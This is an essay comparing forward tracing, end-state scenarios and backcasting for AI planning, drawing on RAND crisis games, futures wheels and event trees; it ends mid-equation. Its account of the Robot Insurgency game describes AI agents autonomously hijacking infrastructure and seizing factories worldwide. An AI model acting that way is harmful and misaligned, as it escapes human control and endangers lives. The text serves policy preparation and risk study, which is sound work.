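# Forward tracing from a single AI event compared with end-state scenarios and backcasting

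## Forward tracing, end-state scenarios and backcasting

Forward tracing, end-state scenarios and backcasting are methods for thinking about futures that nobody can forecast reliably. In forward tracing, people assume that one event has happened and work out its effects, step by step, in several areas of life. An end-state scenario describes a whole future world at a chosen date. In backcasting, people pick a future outcome, wanted or feared, and work back to what would have to happen to bring it about. Military analysts, oil companies and energy researchers shaped these methods in the second half of the twentieth century. People who prepare for dangerous developments in artificial intelligence (AI) now use all of them, and often call the results "scenarios" without saying which kind they mean.

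### One question, worked three ways

Suppose a government wants to know what happens if an AI system can do most remote office work at a tenth of the wage.

As a forward trace, the exercise begins on the morning the system goes on sale, with tax law, unemployment insurance and everything else as they were the night before. Participants trace the effects from there. Firms drop freelancers and outsourcing contracts within weeks, because those are the easiest to end, and permanent staff later, as notice periods run out. Benefit offices receive claims from accountants and project managers who have never filed one. Payroll tax receipts fall while benefit payments rise. A country that earns much of its foreign income from call centres runs short of dollars. Participants finish with a list of needs: weekly layoff figures instead of quarterly ones, more staff at the benefit offices, and a legal way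 to move money to them fast.

Done as a set of end-state scenarios, the exercise starts in 2035 instead of at the launch. In one scenario, dozens of companies sell office AI for almost nothing, former clerks live partly on a public dividend, and the old office districts have become housing. In another, two companies own nearly all the systems, the former clerks work in care and delivery, and the treasury depends on what those two companies agree to pay. Each scenario also covers schools, courts, elections and foreign policy. Nobody has to decide which month the layoffs began. A planner can then ask whether a policy, such as a retraining programme, would be worth having in every scenario.

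Run as a backcast, the exercise starts from an outcome, such as a state that can no longer pay unemployment benefits in 2035. Participants work backward, asking at each step what must have happened just before. They might conclude that claims outgrew revenue because office jobs disappeared faster than other work appeared, and because taxes still fell on wages after income had moved to the owners of AI systems. Cheap office AI, the premise of the government's original question, is now one possible cause of the job losses, alongside a long recession. The exercise produces a set of causes, each of which somebody could act on.

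In the forward trace, the launch is the *assumed event*, the one thing that participants take as given. It is also a *discontinuity*, an abrupt break from a trend, as a sudden large accident caused by AI would be. The labour market, public finances and national security are *contexts*, areas of life in which participants follow the effects. The *background conditions* are everything that participants hold fixed while they do this.

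| | Forward trace | End-state scenario | Backcast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting assumption | One event has happened | A date, and an answer to a few big uncertainties | An outcome, wanted or feared |
| Direction of reasoning | From the event to its effects | Across one moment; the path there is optional | From the outcome to its causes |
| How much of the world | Whatever the effects touch | All of it, in outline | Whatever leads to the outcome |
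| Product | A list of needs | A set of worlds | A set of causes or required steps |

Direction alone does not separate the methods. In *The current state of scenario development*, Bishop, Hines and Collins (2007) sorted 23 techniques by whether people start from the present and work forward or start from the future and work back. They classed twenty as forward and three as backward. The forward group includes the standard method for building end-state scenarios, a grid based on two uncertainties. That is defensible, since participants start from what is uncertain today, but it puts the grid in the same category as a probability tree, a chain of events with a probability on each branch.

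Their catalogue also includes a borderline case called incasting, in which small groups read a paragraph about an extreme future, such as one dominated by multinational corporations, and describe its effects on law, family life, education and work. This resembles forward tracing through several contexts, but the groups start from an end state, so they have no event to measure time from and cannot say which effects come first.

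### Where the methods came from

The RAND Corporation began in 1946 as a research organisation working exclusively for the US Air Force. *The Methodological Basis for Low Carbon Scenarios* (Hughes, 2011) describes how its staff ran role plays and war games in which people played generals on opposing sides. Herman Kahn, RAND's best-known analyst, borrowed the word "scenario" from the film industry. His books on nuclear war used what was effectively forward tracing: he assumed an attack and asked which civil preparations would save more lives. In the 1990s RAND turned this kind of reasoning into seminars called the "Day After" exercises. Officials worked through a crisis, at first a nuclear one and later an attack on computer networks, and debated what the government should have ready.

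End-state scenarios owe their popularity to Royal Dutch Shell, where Pierre Wack led the work in the 1970s. Wack wrote in 1985 that managers should finish the process ready to "question their own model of reality and change it when necessary", a line that Crawford quotes in *A Comprehensive Scenario Intervention Typology*. Wack called the process sterile if it produced no options that were new to the managers. The Shell approach, simplified into the grid of two uncertainties, then spread widely. Bishop and colleagues complain that, as a result, most practitioners do not know that any other technique exists.

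Backcasting got its name in energy policy. Robinson (1982), in *Energy backcasting*, proposed setting policy goals first and then determining how to meet them, and credited Amory Lovins, who had reasoned this way about "soft energy paths" in the 1970s. Robinson (1990), in *Futures under glass*, extended the method to changes over 20 to 100 years and to national problems of environment and development. His definition, which The Cynefin Co reproduces from a 1996 article by Dreborg, is concerned with how people can attain a desirable future and whether it is physically feasible, rather than with which futures are likely. The idea is older than the name, since French planners of the La Prospective school, which Gaston Berger founded in 1957, already wanted an agreed national goal to guide present decisions.

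For Robinson, the end point was a desirable future. Later usage is looser, and Bishop and colleagues allow a catastrophic end point as well as a preferred one. Safety engineers also reason backward, using fault trees, which are diagrams that branch from one accident to the combinations of causes behind it. Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, recommend reasoning in both directions to firms trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or beat people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. They suggest reasoning forward by developing scenarios and examining each for risks, and backward by using the "fishbone method", in which people start from a risk and keep asking why, or how, it might occur.

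### Two typologies

Ducot and Lubben published the earliest general typology of scenarios in 1980. As Crawford presents it, people use a forward scenario to work out what effects follow from given causes, and a backward scenario to work out what could have caused given effects. Ducot and Lubben drew forward scenarios as a cone that widens with distance from the present, because the range of plausible effects grows. They also allowed mixtures, including one in which people start from a situation midway through the period and work back to its causes and forward to its effects.

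That mixture is relevant here because an assumed event sits at such a midpoint. Somebody has to build the office AI, finance it and get it past regulators before anyone can sell it. Participants in a pure forward trace skip those steps. If they ask how the launch came about, they add a short backcast, and the answer may change the background conditions. For example, a world in which regulators approved the system with little scrutiny is already a bit different from today's.

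The most widely used typology classifies scenarios by what the user needs to know. *Scenario types and techniques* (Börjeson, Höjer, Dreborg and colleagues, 2006) starts from three questions: what will happen, what can happen, and how can someone reach a specific target? Each question covers two types of scenario, which *The Field of Scenarios* (Goeminne and Mutombo) describes. Three of these six types matter most here.

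A *what-if scenario* answers the question of what will happen on the condition that some specified near-future event occurs. The event works as a fork, with a separate forecast down each branch, and no branch has to be the most likely one. Forward tracing belongs here. An *external scenario* describes what can happen to factors that the user does not control. It usually looks further ahead than a what-if scenario and leaves the user's own policies out, so that the user can try different policies against it. The 2035 worlds above are of this type. A *transforming scenario* shows how to reach a target when the prevailing structure of society blocks the necessary change. This is the home of backcasting, typically over 25 to 50 years. (The remaining types are the plain forecast, the strategic scenario, which follows the user's own possible decisions, and the preserving scenario, in which adjustments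 to the present system are enough to reach the target.)

The fit is imperfect in two places. Börjeson and colleagues built their third category around targets, so a backcast from a catastrophe doesn't properly belong in it, although the reasoning runs the same way. They also put what-if scenarios in the predictive family, beside ordinary forecasts. This is right, because people who run forward traces predict what will happen after the event, though they might object that they don't claim the event itself will happen.

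Older usage can add to the confusion, because "scenario" now covers both a course of events and a portrait of the final state. Kahn and his co-author Anthony Wiener used the word only for a course of events and called a portrait of the final state an "image of the future", so "end-state scenario" is close to a contradiction in their usage.

### What each method says about probability

This example uses made-up numbers for 100 equally likely futures. In 20 of them a company launches the cheap office AI within five years, and in the other 80 nobody does. Office employment falls by a quarter in 10 of the 20 futures with a launch. It falls as much in 4 of the 80 without one, because of a recession or because firms move the work abroad.

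The *unconditional probability* of the job losses is their share of all the futures, 14 in 100. Their *conditional probability* given a launch is their share of the futures with a launch, 10 in 20, or 50 percent. The *joint probability* of a launch and job losses together is 10 in 100. With L for the launch and J for the job losses, the quantities fit together like this:

$$P(J) = P(J \mid L)\,P(L) + P(J \mid \text{not } L)\,P(\text{not } L) = 0.5 \times 0.2 + 0.05 \times 0.8 = 0.14$$

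Participants in a forward trace try to estimate the probability of job losses given a launch, which is 50 percent here. They can do this very well without learning whether the chance of a launch is 20 percent or 2 percent. An end-state scenario corresponds to a joint probability, because all its features have to hold at once. Suppose a public dividend exists in 4 of the 10 futures that have both the launch and the job losses. A world with all three features then has a probability of 4 in 100, and adding more detail can lower that probability but can't raise it. A backcast starts from the job losses and looks for their causes, so it corresponds to the probability of a launch given the losses. Of the 14 futures with the losses, 10 had a launch, which makes that probability about 71 percent. Most people who backcast list the causes without estimating this probability, and it is easy to confuse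 with the 50 percent.

Bishop and colleagues note that experts' estimates of these quantities often break the rule in the equation above, and that SMIC-PROB-EXPERT, a program by the French futurist Michel Godet, adjusts the estimates until they obey it.

### Blind spots and overconfidence without a forecast

Organisers of such exercises tend to deny that they are predicting anything. CFG, a European think tank, describes the scenarios in its *Advanced AI: Possible Futures* (2025) as "not predictive". Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, suggest that planners treat even forecasts as scenarios. They point out that defence planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. That is sensible, but the exercises are still open to criticism. A fairer test of them comes from Avin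 (2024), who argues in *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures*, a survey of the available tools, that none predicts reliably but that they can widen the range of futures people consider and so spare them some surprises.

A *blind spot* is a kind of outcome or cause that people using a method tend to leave out because of how the method works, so by that test it is a real failure. Forgetting to invite a tax lawyer is only bad organisation. But a forward trace from the office AI will miss the 4 futures in which a recession or offshoring destroys the jobs, whoever is invited, because the trace starts from the launch. A backcast from those job losses can include the recession, but it leaves out any good that cheap office AI might do, such as affordable legal advice, unless that good somehow helps cause the losses.

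End-state scenario sets leave out plausible futures when their makers cut them to a readable size. CFG began with nine yes-or-no questions about AI, which allow 512 combinations, and aimed for about ten scenarios. Its team left out futures in which powerful models are free for anyone to download and no large-scale misuse follows. The team said this was "not because it is unlikely", but because misuse mattered more for policy and the number of scenarios had to stay manageable. Those are good reasons, but a reader who sees only the finished set could still conclude that open release always ends badly. The team did ask outside experts to look for plausible scenarios it had missed.

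*Overconfidence* means holding a probability further from one half, or a range narrower, than the evidence supports. Participants in the forward trace might leave 95 percent sure that a launch would overwhelm the benefit offices, when the evidence supports 70. They would be overconfident about a conditional probability, even though they haven't predicted that the launch will happen. They would also be overconfident if they expected between two and three million job losses when the evidence supports a range from half a million to six million. Moving from 1 percent to 10 percent on too little evidence is an overestimate, and possibly a harmful one, but it isn't overconfidence in this sense because the probability moves towards one half.

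Such errors are hard to catch because a claim about what follows a launch can't be tested directly if nobody launches anything. It is often better to check the claim against evidence from outside the exercise, such as how quickly firms cut staff after earlier drops in the price of a substitute.

A ministry that spends money preparing only for the four worlds in its scenario set is acting as though all others had a probability near zero, whatever disclaimer it attaches to the set. Convergence Analysis, a research group that promotes scenario planning for AI as a complement to forecasting, concedes that any given strategy will probably work in some scenarios and fail in others, and that someone then has to decide which scenarios are more likely.

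## Fixing the event and the world around it

Before participants can trace effects forward, the organisers of an exercise have to decide what happens, when it happens, and what the rest of the world looks like at that moment. These decisions determine much of what participants can find. The RAND Corporation has explained its choices in some detail for the Day After AGI exercises, a series of games in which officials and analysts advise an American president during an imaginary AI crisis.

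### Two hours and two turns

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a game that 10 to 16 people can play in two hours without preparation. RAND made the game this easy to play so that its staff could run the same crisis many times with different people. In the runs the paper covers, players act as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president on security. A facilitator plays the National Security Advisor and chairs the meeting. Each player represents the interests of an office but doesn't have to imitate anyone who has held that office.

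In the first turn, an expert briefs the players on an unfolding crisis. The players ask questions, argue about aims and options, and settle on advice for the president. By the second turn the crisis has changed, usually for the worse. The expert briefs them again, they advise again, and the facilitator asks what they now think of their first advice. Some groups also do a short backcast, in which they look for what could have prevented the crisis or limited the damage. RAND analysts then compare the notes from several runs to find the issues that determined players' decisions, the capabilities players wished they had, and the plans (RAND calls them playbooks) they wished already existed.

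The crisis takes place 12 to 18 months after the day of the game. The designers chose a near date because AI is improving fast and they wanted to know what a crisis could look like soon. They tell players to assume that technology and geopolitics have not changed significantly by then, computer systems have about the same weaknesses as today, and national politics has the same general tone. Anything the scenario doesn't mention stays as it is in the year of play.

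When RAND published its first results, it had run nine scenarios a total of 52 times, for more than 1,400 player hours, according to Girven, who writes about the games for RAND. That works out at 13 or 14 players a game. RAND now says in *"Day After" AGI Games* that it has run hundreds of games. Not all of them are about security. Sytsma (2026), in *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios*, draws on 26 games about economic disruption.

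### An attack without a culprit

RAND ran Robot Insurgency four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025. The player lists total 50 people, of whom 17 were current or former government officials and the rest analysts from RAND and elsewhere. One group consisted of 11 officials, while another had nine junior analysts and one official among its 12 players. The researchers also changed the scenario slightly between runs. Points raised in all four groups therefore deserve more weight than those raised in just one, and Smith and colleagues usually specify which is which.

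When the first turn opens, unknown attackers have hijacked self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the control systems of water and power plants across the United States, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries report similar attacks. In the second turn, set a week later, the players learn that AI agents carried out the attack on their own. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and are taking control of factories, but they don't communicate and nobody knows their goals.

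Players' recommendations in the first turn depended on whom they suspected. If China had launched the attack, they regarded it as an act of war and wanted to forestall further Chinese moves, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad international coalition, preferably including China. If a rogue AI agent had done it, they wanted to work with China at once to lock down networks and stop the spread. These responses exclude one another, since a government can hardly mobilise against China in the strait while asking Chinese officials to help it search the world's data centres.

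Suppose, for illustration, that the players think there is a 50 percent chance that China did it, a 20 percent chance that terrorists did, and a 30 percent chance that no human was in control. If they respond as though China did it, they have a 50 percent chance of being wrong. If no human was in control, they will also have threatened the country whose help they most need. The ability to identify the attacker within hours would be very valuable, and players in every group suggested investing in it. They also looked for measures that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening defences around critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating suspect data centres, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles.

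The first turn isn't strictly a forward trace. The organisers fix the attack but leave its cause open, so players spend much of the turn reasoning backward to a culprit. They can trace the effects of a loss of control only in the second turn, when they know that it has happened. People who have spent half a game not knowing who the attacker is will naturally ask for a better way to find out, so their wish for faster attribution may partly reflect the game's design. The finding that the responses exclude one another is more reliable because it depends mainly on the options themselves and much less on what the players lacked. RAND may test the wish for faster attribution in later runs by giving players that ability and seeing whether it helps.

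### What other events bring out

The event in Two Moonshots is a piece of news, and it injures no one. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*, report on six runs in which players first learned that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company announced that it had crossed a threshold it called AGI and asked the government for support. Players had to judge whether these technical claims were true and whether the first country to reach AGI would keep its lead. Those who mainly feared falling behind China wanted to speed up American work or hold back China's. Those who mainly feared for humanity were more willing to give up some of the lead to reach an understanding with China.

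Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*, cover ten exercises with 119 participants. Here somebody accidentally releases a virus that an AI model generated, a pandemic follows, and several governments and other groups race to get similar weapons. The participants' highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning. (Girven also mentions a scenario called Cyber Surprise.)

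Players who faced a cyberattack asked for ways to trace cyberattacks, players who faced a pandemic asked for ways to spot pandemics, and players who faced boasts about AGI asked for ways to check them. These requests are all reasonable, but a government that can fund only one can't learn from the games which to choose, because each game takes its event as given and includes no estimate of how likely it is. Such a government may find it more useful that the advice in all three games depended on somebody being able to tell the players quickly what AI systems had done or could do.

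The event also affects who takes part. For Robot Insurgency, RAND invited people from the Departments of War, State, the Treasury and Commerce and from the intelligence agencies. That list is sensible for a cyberattack, but it may also help explain why only two of the four groups chose to discuss how the public would react.

### A world otherwise like today's

The instruction to leave the world unchanged has several advantages. If the players in Robot Insurgency also had to imagine a new president, a recession and a war in Europe, nobody could tell which of these had led to a given recommendation. The instruction also makes the game practical for busy people, because a Treasury official already knows the department's powers, staff and rivals and can start arguing within minutes. For a game set in 2035, somebody would first have to write a description of the future Treasury, and the official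 would have to read it. The game's plans also fit existing agencies, so an official can ask for them in the next budget.

Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, explicitly defended the assumption in 2022 and named it *nearcasting*. He wanted to make decisions, including grants, that depended on questions such as how serious the threat is of a world run by misaligned AI (AI whose aims conflict with people's). Estimates of that risk ranged from about 1 percent to about 99 percent, partly because nobody knew when or how transformative AI would arrive, and it might be decades away. Karnofsky proposed answering such questions as if transformative AI arrived in a world relatively similar to today's. In one version, companies build it soon, with methods like the ones they already use. He compared this to asking where a ship is pointed now instead of where it will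 end up.

The assumption that the world will look much like today's is also most accurate in the futures where preparing now matters most. If transformative AI is one year away, the world will have changed little by then, and people will have to rely on whatever they have already prepared. If it is 20 years away, they will have time to redo the analysis several times.

One reader objected that the name "nearcasting" makes the method sound as credible as "nowcasting", the practice of estimating current conditions in fields such as meteorology. Nowcasters soon find out whether they were right, while nearcasters may never find out. The objection seems fair, though it applies more to the name than to the method. Karnofsky's own comparison with a ship's heading points to a different limitation, which is that a nearcast is only useful to people who keep checking it.

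A more serious problem is that the world would probably have changed before an AI system could cause the event. Agents that can take over factories on several continents are unlikely to appear without weaker predecessors. Some of those would have broken into banks or hospitals first, and insurers, network operators and legislators would have reacted. The players in Robot Insurgency meet the strongest agents in a world where none of this has happened.

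The date has passed, so we can now roughly check the assumption. Although the general design looks 12 to 18 months ahead, Smith and colleagues place the Robot Insurgency attack in late 2025 or early 2026, about a year or less after the first runs. In October 2026, *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) still described the first significant real-world harm from unsafe AI as something to come. But the background had changed. Another RAND report, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), compared AI agents with people at breaking into computer systems and reached the conclusion in its title. Curi describes a campaign against South Korean financial organisations in which one hacker allegedly used AI tools to steal the data of tens of thousands of bank customers. American politicians had proposed banning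 superintelligence, pausing advanced AI development, and requiring a kill switch on advanced systems. When the players of 2025 complained that the government had little ability to shut down dangerous machines, they had no such bills to discuss.

For AI and computer security, the assumption that "little changed" held for less than 18 months. It has probably stayed more accurate for things that change more slowly, such as the equipment in water plants.

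The office AI from the opening example can show how much difference the assumption makes. In that example, 10 of the 20 futures with a launch had the job losses. Now suppose that in 5 of the 20 the launch comes suddenly, in a world much like today's, and 4 of these 5 have the job losses. In the other 15, weaker and dearer systems come first, so firms and workers have had time to adjust, and 6 of the 15 have the job losses. With L and J as before, and B for a background like today's, the probability of job losses given a launch is

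$$P(J \mid L) = P(J \mid L, B)\,P(B \mid L) + P(J \mid L, \text{not } B)\,P(\text{not } B \mid L) = 0.8 \times 0.25 + 0.4 \times 0.75 = 0.5$$

Participants who hold the background fixed are estimating the 0.8. If they report it as the chance of job losses after a launch, their estimate is 30 percentage points too high, even though they made no mistake within the exercise. With other numbers, it could just as easily be too low, for instance if weaker systems had reduced savings and public budgets before the launch instead of giving people time to adjust.

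The organisers can reduce the error by asking what the event presupposes and adding that to the background. RAND's rules allow this, since the world stays the same only where the scenario doesn't specify a change. According to Curi, top planners at AI companies did something similar in October 2026, when they assumed that Democrats would be ascendant after the midterm elections and would move fast to shut down AI. But each addition takes up briefing time and makes the result apply to fewer futures, so the organisers have to keep the list short.

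### How often technologies jump

A forward trace begins with a discontinuity, so it helps to know how common discontinuities are. AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, looked for them in data on 38 trends from the history of technology, including the height of the tallest structures, the speed of messages across the Atlantic and the power of explosives. It published the results in *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020).

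They measured a jump by how many years early it came. Suppose a technology stood at 600 units five years ago and had been gaining 2 units a year, and a new invention takes it to 800. At the old rate, those 200 units would have taken 100 years. They took five, so the jump is worth 95 years:

$$\frac{800 - 600}{2} - 5 = 95$$

The researchers called a jump large if it was worth at least 100 years of progress, and robust if it clearly broke with the earlier trend, which they had to judge by eye. Twelve of the 38 trends had at least one jump that was both large and robust. Ten events caused all of these jumps. One was the development of nuclear weapons. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from roughly half the power of the same weight of TNT to twice its power, and the bombs of 1945 raised that to about 4,500 times.

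On average, the researchers found one large, robust jump per trend per thousand years, which is about a 0.15 percent chance for a single trend over 18 months. They picked trends that they thought likely to contain jumps, so this is not the rate for technology in general. They describe it as a loose upper bound for similar trends.

This figure shouldn't be applied to the event in a RAND game, though, because the average includes long, slow stretches of history, and measuring jumps in years makes them almost impossible to find in a fast-moving field. If some measure of AI doubles every year, a jump of ten years means a factor of about 1,000, and a jump of 100 years a factor of about 10 to the power of 30. AI Impacts found no jump of even ten years in the ratings of the best chess programs from 1984 to 2018, or in the error rate of AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition program that helped start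 the current boom in AI, though they had only two years of earlier results to compare AlexNet with. A smooth trend of this kind can still overwhelm a benefit office that plans one year at a time.

Smooth progress can also produce an abrupt event when it crosses a threshold. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, gives the example of the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic in 1919, which was about four times as fast as the best passenger liner. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for years, but those gains affected Atlantic crossings all at once, when a plane could finally fly some 1,600 miles without landing. Office AI might have a similarly abrupt effect if employers ignore it until it makes few enough mistakes to work unsupervised.

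On the other hand, a large technical jump may change very little. Grace describes the *Great Eastern* of 1858, a ship that seems to have weighed about five times as much as any before it. It lost money for years and never filled its holds. The first transatlantic telegraph cable, laid the same year, cut the time to send a short message from over a week to hours, but it worked for only about a month, and a ship would have been faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words. Organisers choosing an event to trace should therefore look for one that many people would have to respond to, and give less weight to how far it departs from a technical trend.

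Makers of end-state scenarios have often made the opposite mistake of leaving out abrupt breaks. The attacks of 11 September 2001 made this harder to defend. *Writing on the Wall* (van Notten, 2005), a doctoral thesis on scenario development in times of discontinuity, treats the attacks as a symbol of a general feeling that the world had become discontinuous. Yet after the recession that began in 2008, many scenario analysts still concluded that short-lived events would have little effect on long-term patterns. In a forward trace, participants at least have to spend two hours on an abrupt change of some kind.

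### A danger with no first day

In the trends that AI Impacts studied, large, robust jumps accounted for an average of 14 percent of total progress. The other 86 percent came in smaller or less clear steps, and some dangers may arrive that way too. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues describe one such danger, which requires neither an attack nor an AI rebellion. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. As AI becomes a cheaper substitute in one role after another, that dependence weakens, and so does people's influence. Losses in one area can speed up losses in others. For example, a government that raises most of its revenue from AI companies has less reason to listen to voters who want those companies restrained.

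Gradual disempowerment is hard to turn into a Day After game because it has no single event for the game to follow. In Robot Insurgency, a week passes between turns, and almost nothing would happen in a week of gradual disempowerment. The organisers could start from a milestone, such as the first year in which a government collects more tax from AI companies than from wages. But the milestone would be a symptom, so players would start with much of the damage done and might conclude that the problem began that year.

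Organisers' reasons for choosing an event tend to steer them away from such cases. Smith and colleagues write that it is unclear what a loss of control over AI would look like, and that they chose to emphasise it because people often describe the potential risk as very large. That is a good reason to study it, but it also means that RAND's scenarios are not a sample of likely futures, and a reader of the whole series could conclude that AI dangers are mostly sudden.

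### The charge that these stories follow a script

Curi reports that top executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies are privately working through what would follow a catastrophic AI event. They think it will most likely be a cyberattack that cuts people off from financial services, the internet, or even power and water. They focus on the politics around the event, particularly a public and political revolt against their industry. Many industry insiders told Curi they expected a major event within six to 12 months. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company does not treat its scenarios as inevitable, and Anthropic declined to comment.

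In *The Day After 2*, a reply to that article, Lawson (2026) argues that American cybersecurity policy has followed the same failed script for thirty years. People who use the script assume that a catastrophe is inevitable, that the public will panic, and that Washington will act only afterwards unless fear of the scenario moves it sooner. Journalists then report that serious people are worried and present the worry as evidence of the threat. Lawson's example from RAND's past is a 1996 study based on a game in which Iran launched devastating cyberattacks on its neighbours and the United States. He writes that cyberattacks have so far been the least effective of Iran's responses in the present war.

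He is right that a worrying scenario is not evidence of a threat. The insiders' estimate of six to 12 months is a separate claim, an ordinary forecast that anyone can check in October 2027.

Smith and colleagues think the US government is unlikely to deal with the effects of AGI mainly by making policy in advance, because those effects could be so large and their form is so uncertain. They expect policy to develop through crises and specific incidents instead, so they want officials to have plans ready when one comes. This argument for planning around crises doesn't depend on any particular catastrophe, and Lawson accepts much of it. He says contingency planning under uncertainty is important, and that not all such exercises amount to telling ghost stories around a table.

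However, RAND's reason includes the part of the script in which Washington waits for the disaster. If officials come to believe that part, they may focus on the response and neglect prevention. This is a good argument for doing the backcast in every run.

Lawson also objects that the people who tell disaster stories tend to benefit from the policies that follow. This objection seems stronger against the companies than against RAND. The companies' exercises are private, and Curi writes that their planning focuses mainly on racing to educate members of Congress, whose future laws the executives want to shape. RAND publishes its scenarios and findings, so outsiders can dispute them. It also names its donors, who include Open Philanthropy and the investor Jaan Tallinn, both long-standing funders of work on AI risk. RAND states that its donors have no influence over the results.

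The Iranian example is harder to judge. The 1996 game may have rested on a far-fetched event. But American organisations have also had thirty years to improve their defences, partly in response to warnings like that one, and we can't tell from a single war which explanation is right.

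## Following the effects through several contexts

Once the event and the background are fixed, participants can ask what happens next. They could talk it through, as the players in the RAND games do, but then the discussion depends a good deal on which effect somebody mentions first. They can be more thorough with two simple diagrams, a futures wheel to find effects and an event tree to estimate how likely those effects are.

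### The futures wheel

Jerome Glenn invented the futures wheel in 1971 as a graduate student in education and published it the next year. Glenn (2021), in *The Futures Wheel*, calls it a kind of structured brainstorming. A group leader writes an event in the middle of a sheet of paper, for example "an AI system does most remote office work at a tenth of the wage". The group calls out consequences, and the leader writes each of these first-order effects at the end of a spoke. The leader then tells the group to forget the original event and name the most likely consequences of each first-order effect. The answers form a second ring.

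*The Futures Wheel* (Bengston, 2015), a guide to the method for natural resource managers, adds two rules. The first is that only direct effects of the event belong in the first ring. Firms dropping their freelancers would qualify, but a fall in income tax revenue would not, because people have to lose pay first. The second is that the group finishes each ring before starting the next, since people who follow one chain of effects outward think linearly and have poorer ideas. Most groups stop at the third ring because the links beyond it become too tenuous.

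The group can then draw links between branches. In the office example, unpaid wages lead to unpaid mortgages, which hurt the banks. Layoffs lead to benefit claims and so to more government borrowing. Banks hold government bonds, so another link runs from public finances to the banks. Some links form loops. A bank that has lost money lends less, so more firms cut staff and more mortgages go unpaid.

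Glenn grew dissatisfied with his first version because it did not always produce a broad enough range of effects. Economists, for instance, tended to list economic effects. In his second version, the group has to consider areas chosen in advance, such as politics, culture, technology and public welfare. This is the version that suits a forward trace through several contexts, but Glenn says people have used it far less than the original.

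Wheels also grow very fast, and Glenn calls the result of an undisciplined session "intellectual spaghetti". Bengston describes a wheel about northern American forests all growing old together, which had 5 first-order effects, 26 second-order and 122 third-order. A broad change can have 20 first-order effects, and if each effect leads to five more, which is typical, the second ring has 100 and the third has 500.

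Groups can cope with this by scoring each effect for likelihood and desirability, or by circling effects that together form a theme, as a workshop guide from the European Commission suggests. Bengston mainly advises picking a narrow change, which is hard to do with the office AI because it is a very broad one. If the organisers narrowed it to one insurer replacing its claims staff, the wheel would fit on the paper, but the effects on public finances and banks would nearly vanish.

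### Wheels by people and by AI agents

The contents of a wheel depend heavily on who fills it in. Fröhling, Giaconia and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Agent-Supported Foresight for AI Systemic Risks* by having people and AI agents make wheels for the same four uses of AI: a chatbot companion, a soft toy that answers children's science questions, a "griefbot" that imitates a dead relative, and a hypothetical app that matches people who want to die with providers of assisted death.

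The human participants were 42 experts, such as teachers for the toy and psychologists for the griefbot, and 42 laypeople. They all worked alone, 48 without AI help and 36 with the option of asking an AI system for suggestions. The agents were six copies of a small language model, GPT-4.1 mini, each assigned an attitude to AI, from alarmed to enthusiastic. In a pilot without these attitudes, more than 90 percent of the final consequences were risks. In one wheel for the chatbot, the six agents produced 19 first-order, 60 second-order and 100 third-order consequences. The researchers then used language models to separate risks from benefits and remove duplicates.

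A panel of 170 experts rated 110 of the agents' risks and judged 103 of them systemic, meaning roughly that the harm could spread widely through markets or society. Another 120 experts rated 89 risks from the human wheels on the same form. Neither panel knew whether a risk came from a person or an agent. In most lists from people working without AI, between 12 and 43 percent of the risks were systemic, but the share was 100 percent for the doctors and nurses who considered the death app. The raters found the human risks less novel than the agents' but more likely and more severe.

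The agents listed no environmental risks and few technical ones. They also missed details that specialists would think of. Seven specialists who reviewed the lists added 19 risks, including electronic waste from millions of toys, griefbots taking over funeral arrangements, and a child reporting abuse only to the toy, so that no adult hears of it.

People wrote mostly about loneliness, damaged relationships and lawsuits, and much less about governments and markets. Fröhling and colleagues report that political and economic concerns were entirely absent from the human responses, but the human lists do include people losing their jobs, falling toy sales, and corporations gaining monopolies on assisted suicide. The reported absence seems to be partly a result of how they sorted the risks, because an AI model assigned each one to a single category.

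The agents' high score for systemic risks partly measures how well they followed instructions, because their instructions for the third ring asked for systemic consequences and defined the term. The score is also weak evidence that the risks are real. One of the agents' chains for the chatbot companion ended in "widespread social unrest and instability", and one specialist doubted that griefbots could cause a collapse of social cohesion. Almost any chain will reach social collapse if somebody extends it far enough. Glenn warns against believing that a single fact is enough to set off an avalanche of effects.

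Fröhling and colleagues recommend using agents for breadth and people for judgement, which also seems sensible for a forward trace. Newer models may leave smaller gaps than GPT-4.1 mini did, although GPT-5's output also included almost no environmental effects. The human lists might also have been better if people had worked in groups and built on each other's ideas, as they usually do with a futures wheel.

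### Adding probabilities

A futures wheel shows that mass layoffs could overwhelm income support, but not how likely that is. To estimate the likelihood, analysts can use an event tree, a diagram that branches forward from one event to its possible consequences, with a probability on each branch. Engineers use event trees to study nuclear plants, chemical plants and dams.

The Bureau of Reclamation's *Event Trees*, a chapter in an American dam safety manual, gives the rules. The branches at each fork should cover every possibility without overlapping, so their probabilities add up to one. Each probability assumes that everything earlier on the path has happened. Analysts multiply the probabilities along a path to find the chance of the whole sequence, then add the results for all paths that lead to the same outcome to find the chance of that outcome.

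Here is the office example as an event tree, with a new set of invented numbers. Once the AI system is on sale, the chance of fast adoption is 0.5. If adoption is fast, the chance of mass layoffs is 0.6. If mass layoffs follow, the chance that income support fails, so that people go months without payment, is 0.5. With E for the event, A for fast adoption, M for mass layoffs and S for the failure of income support, the chain is

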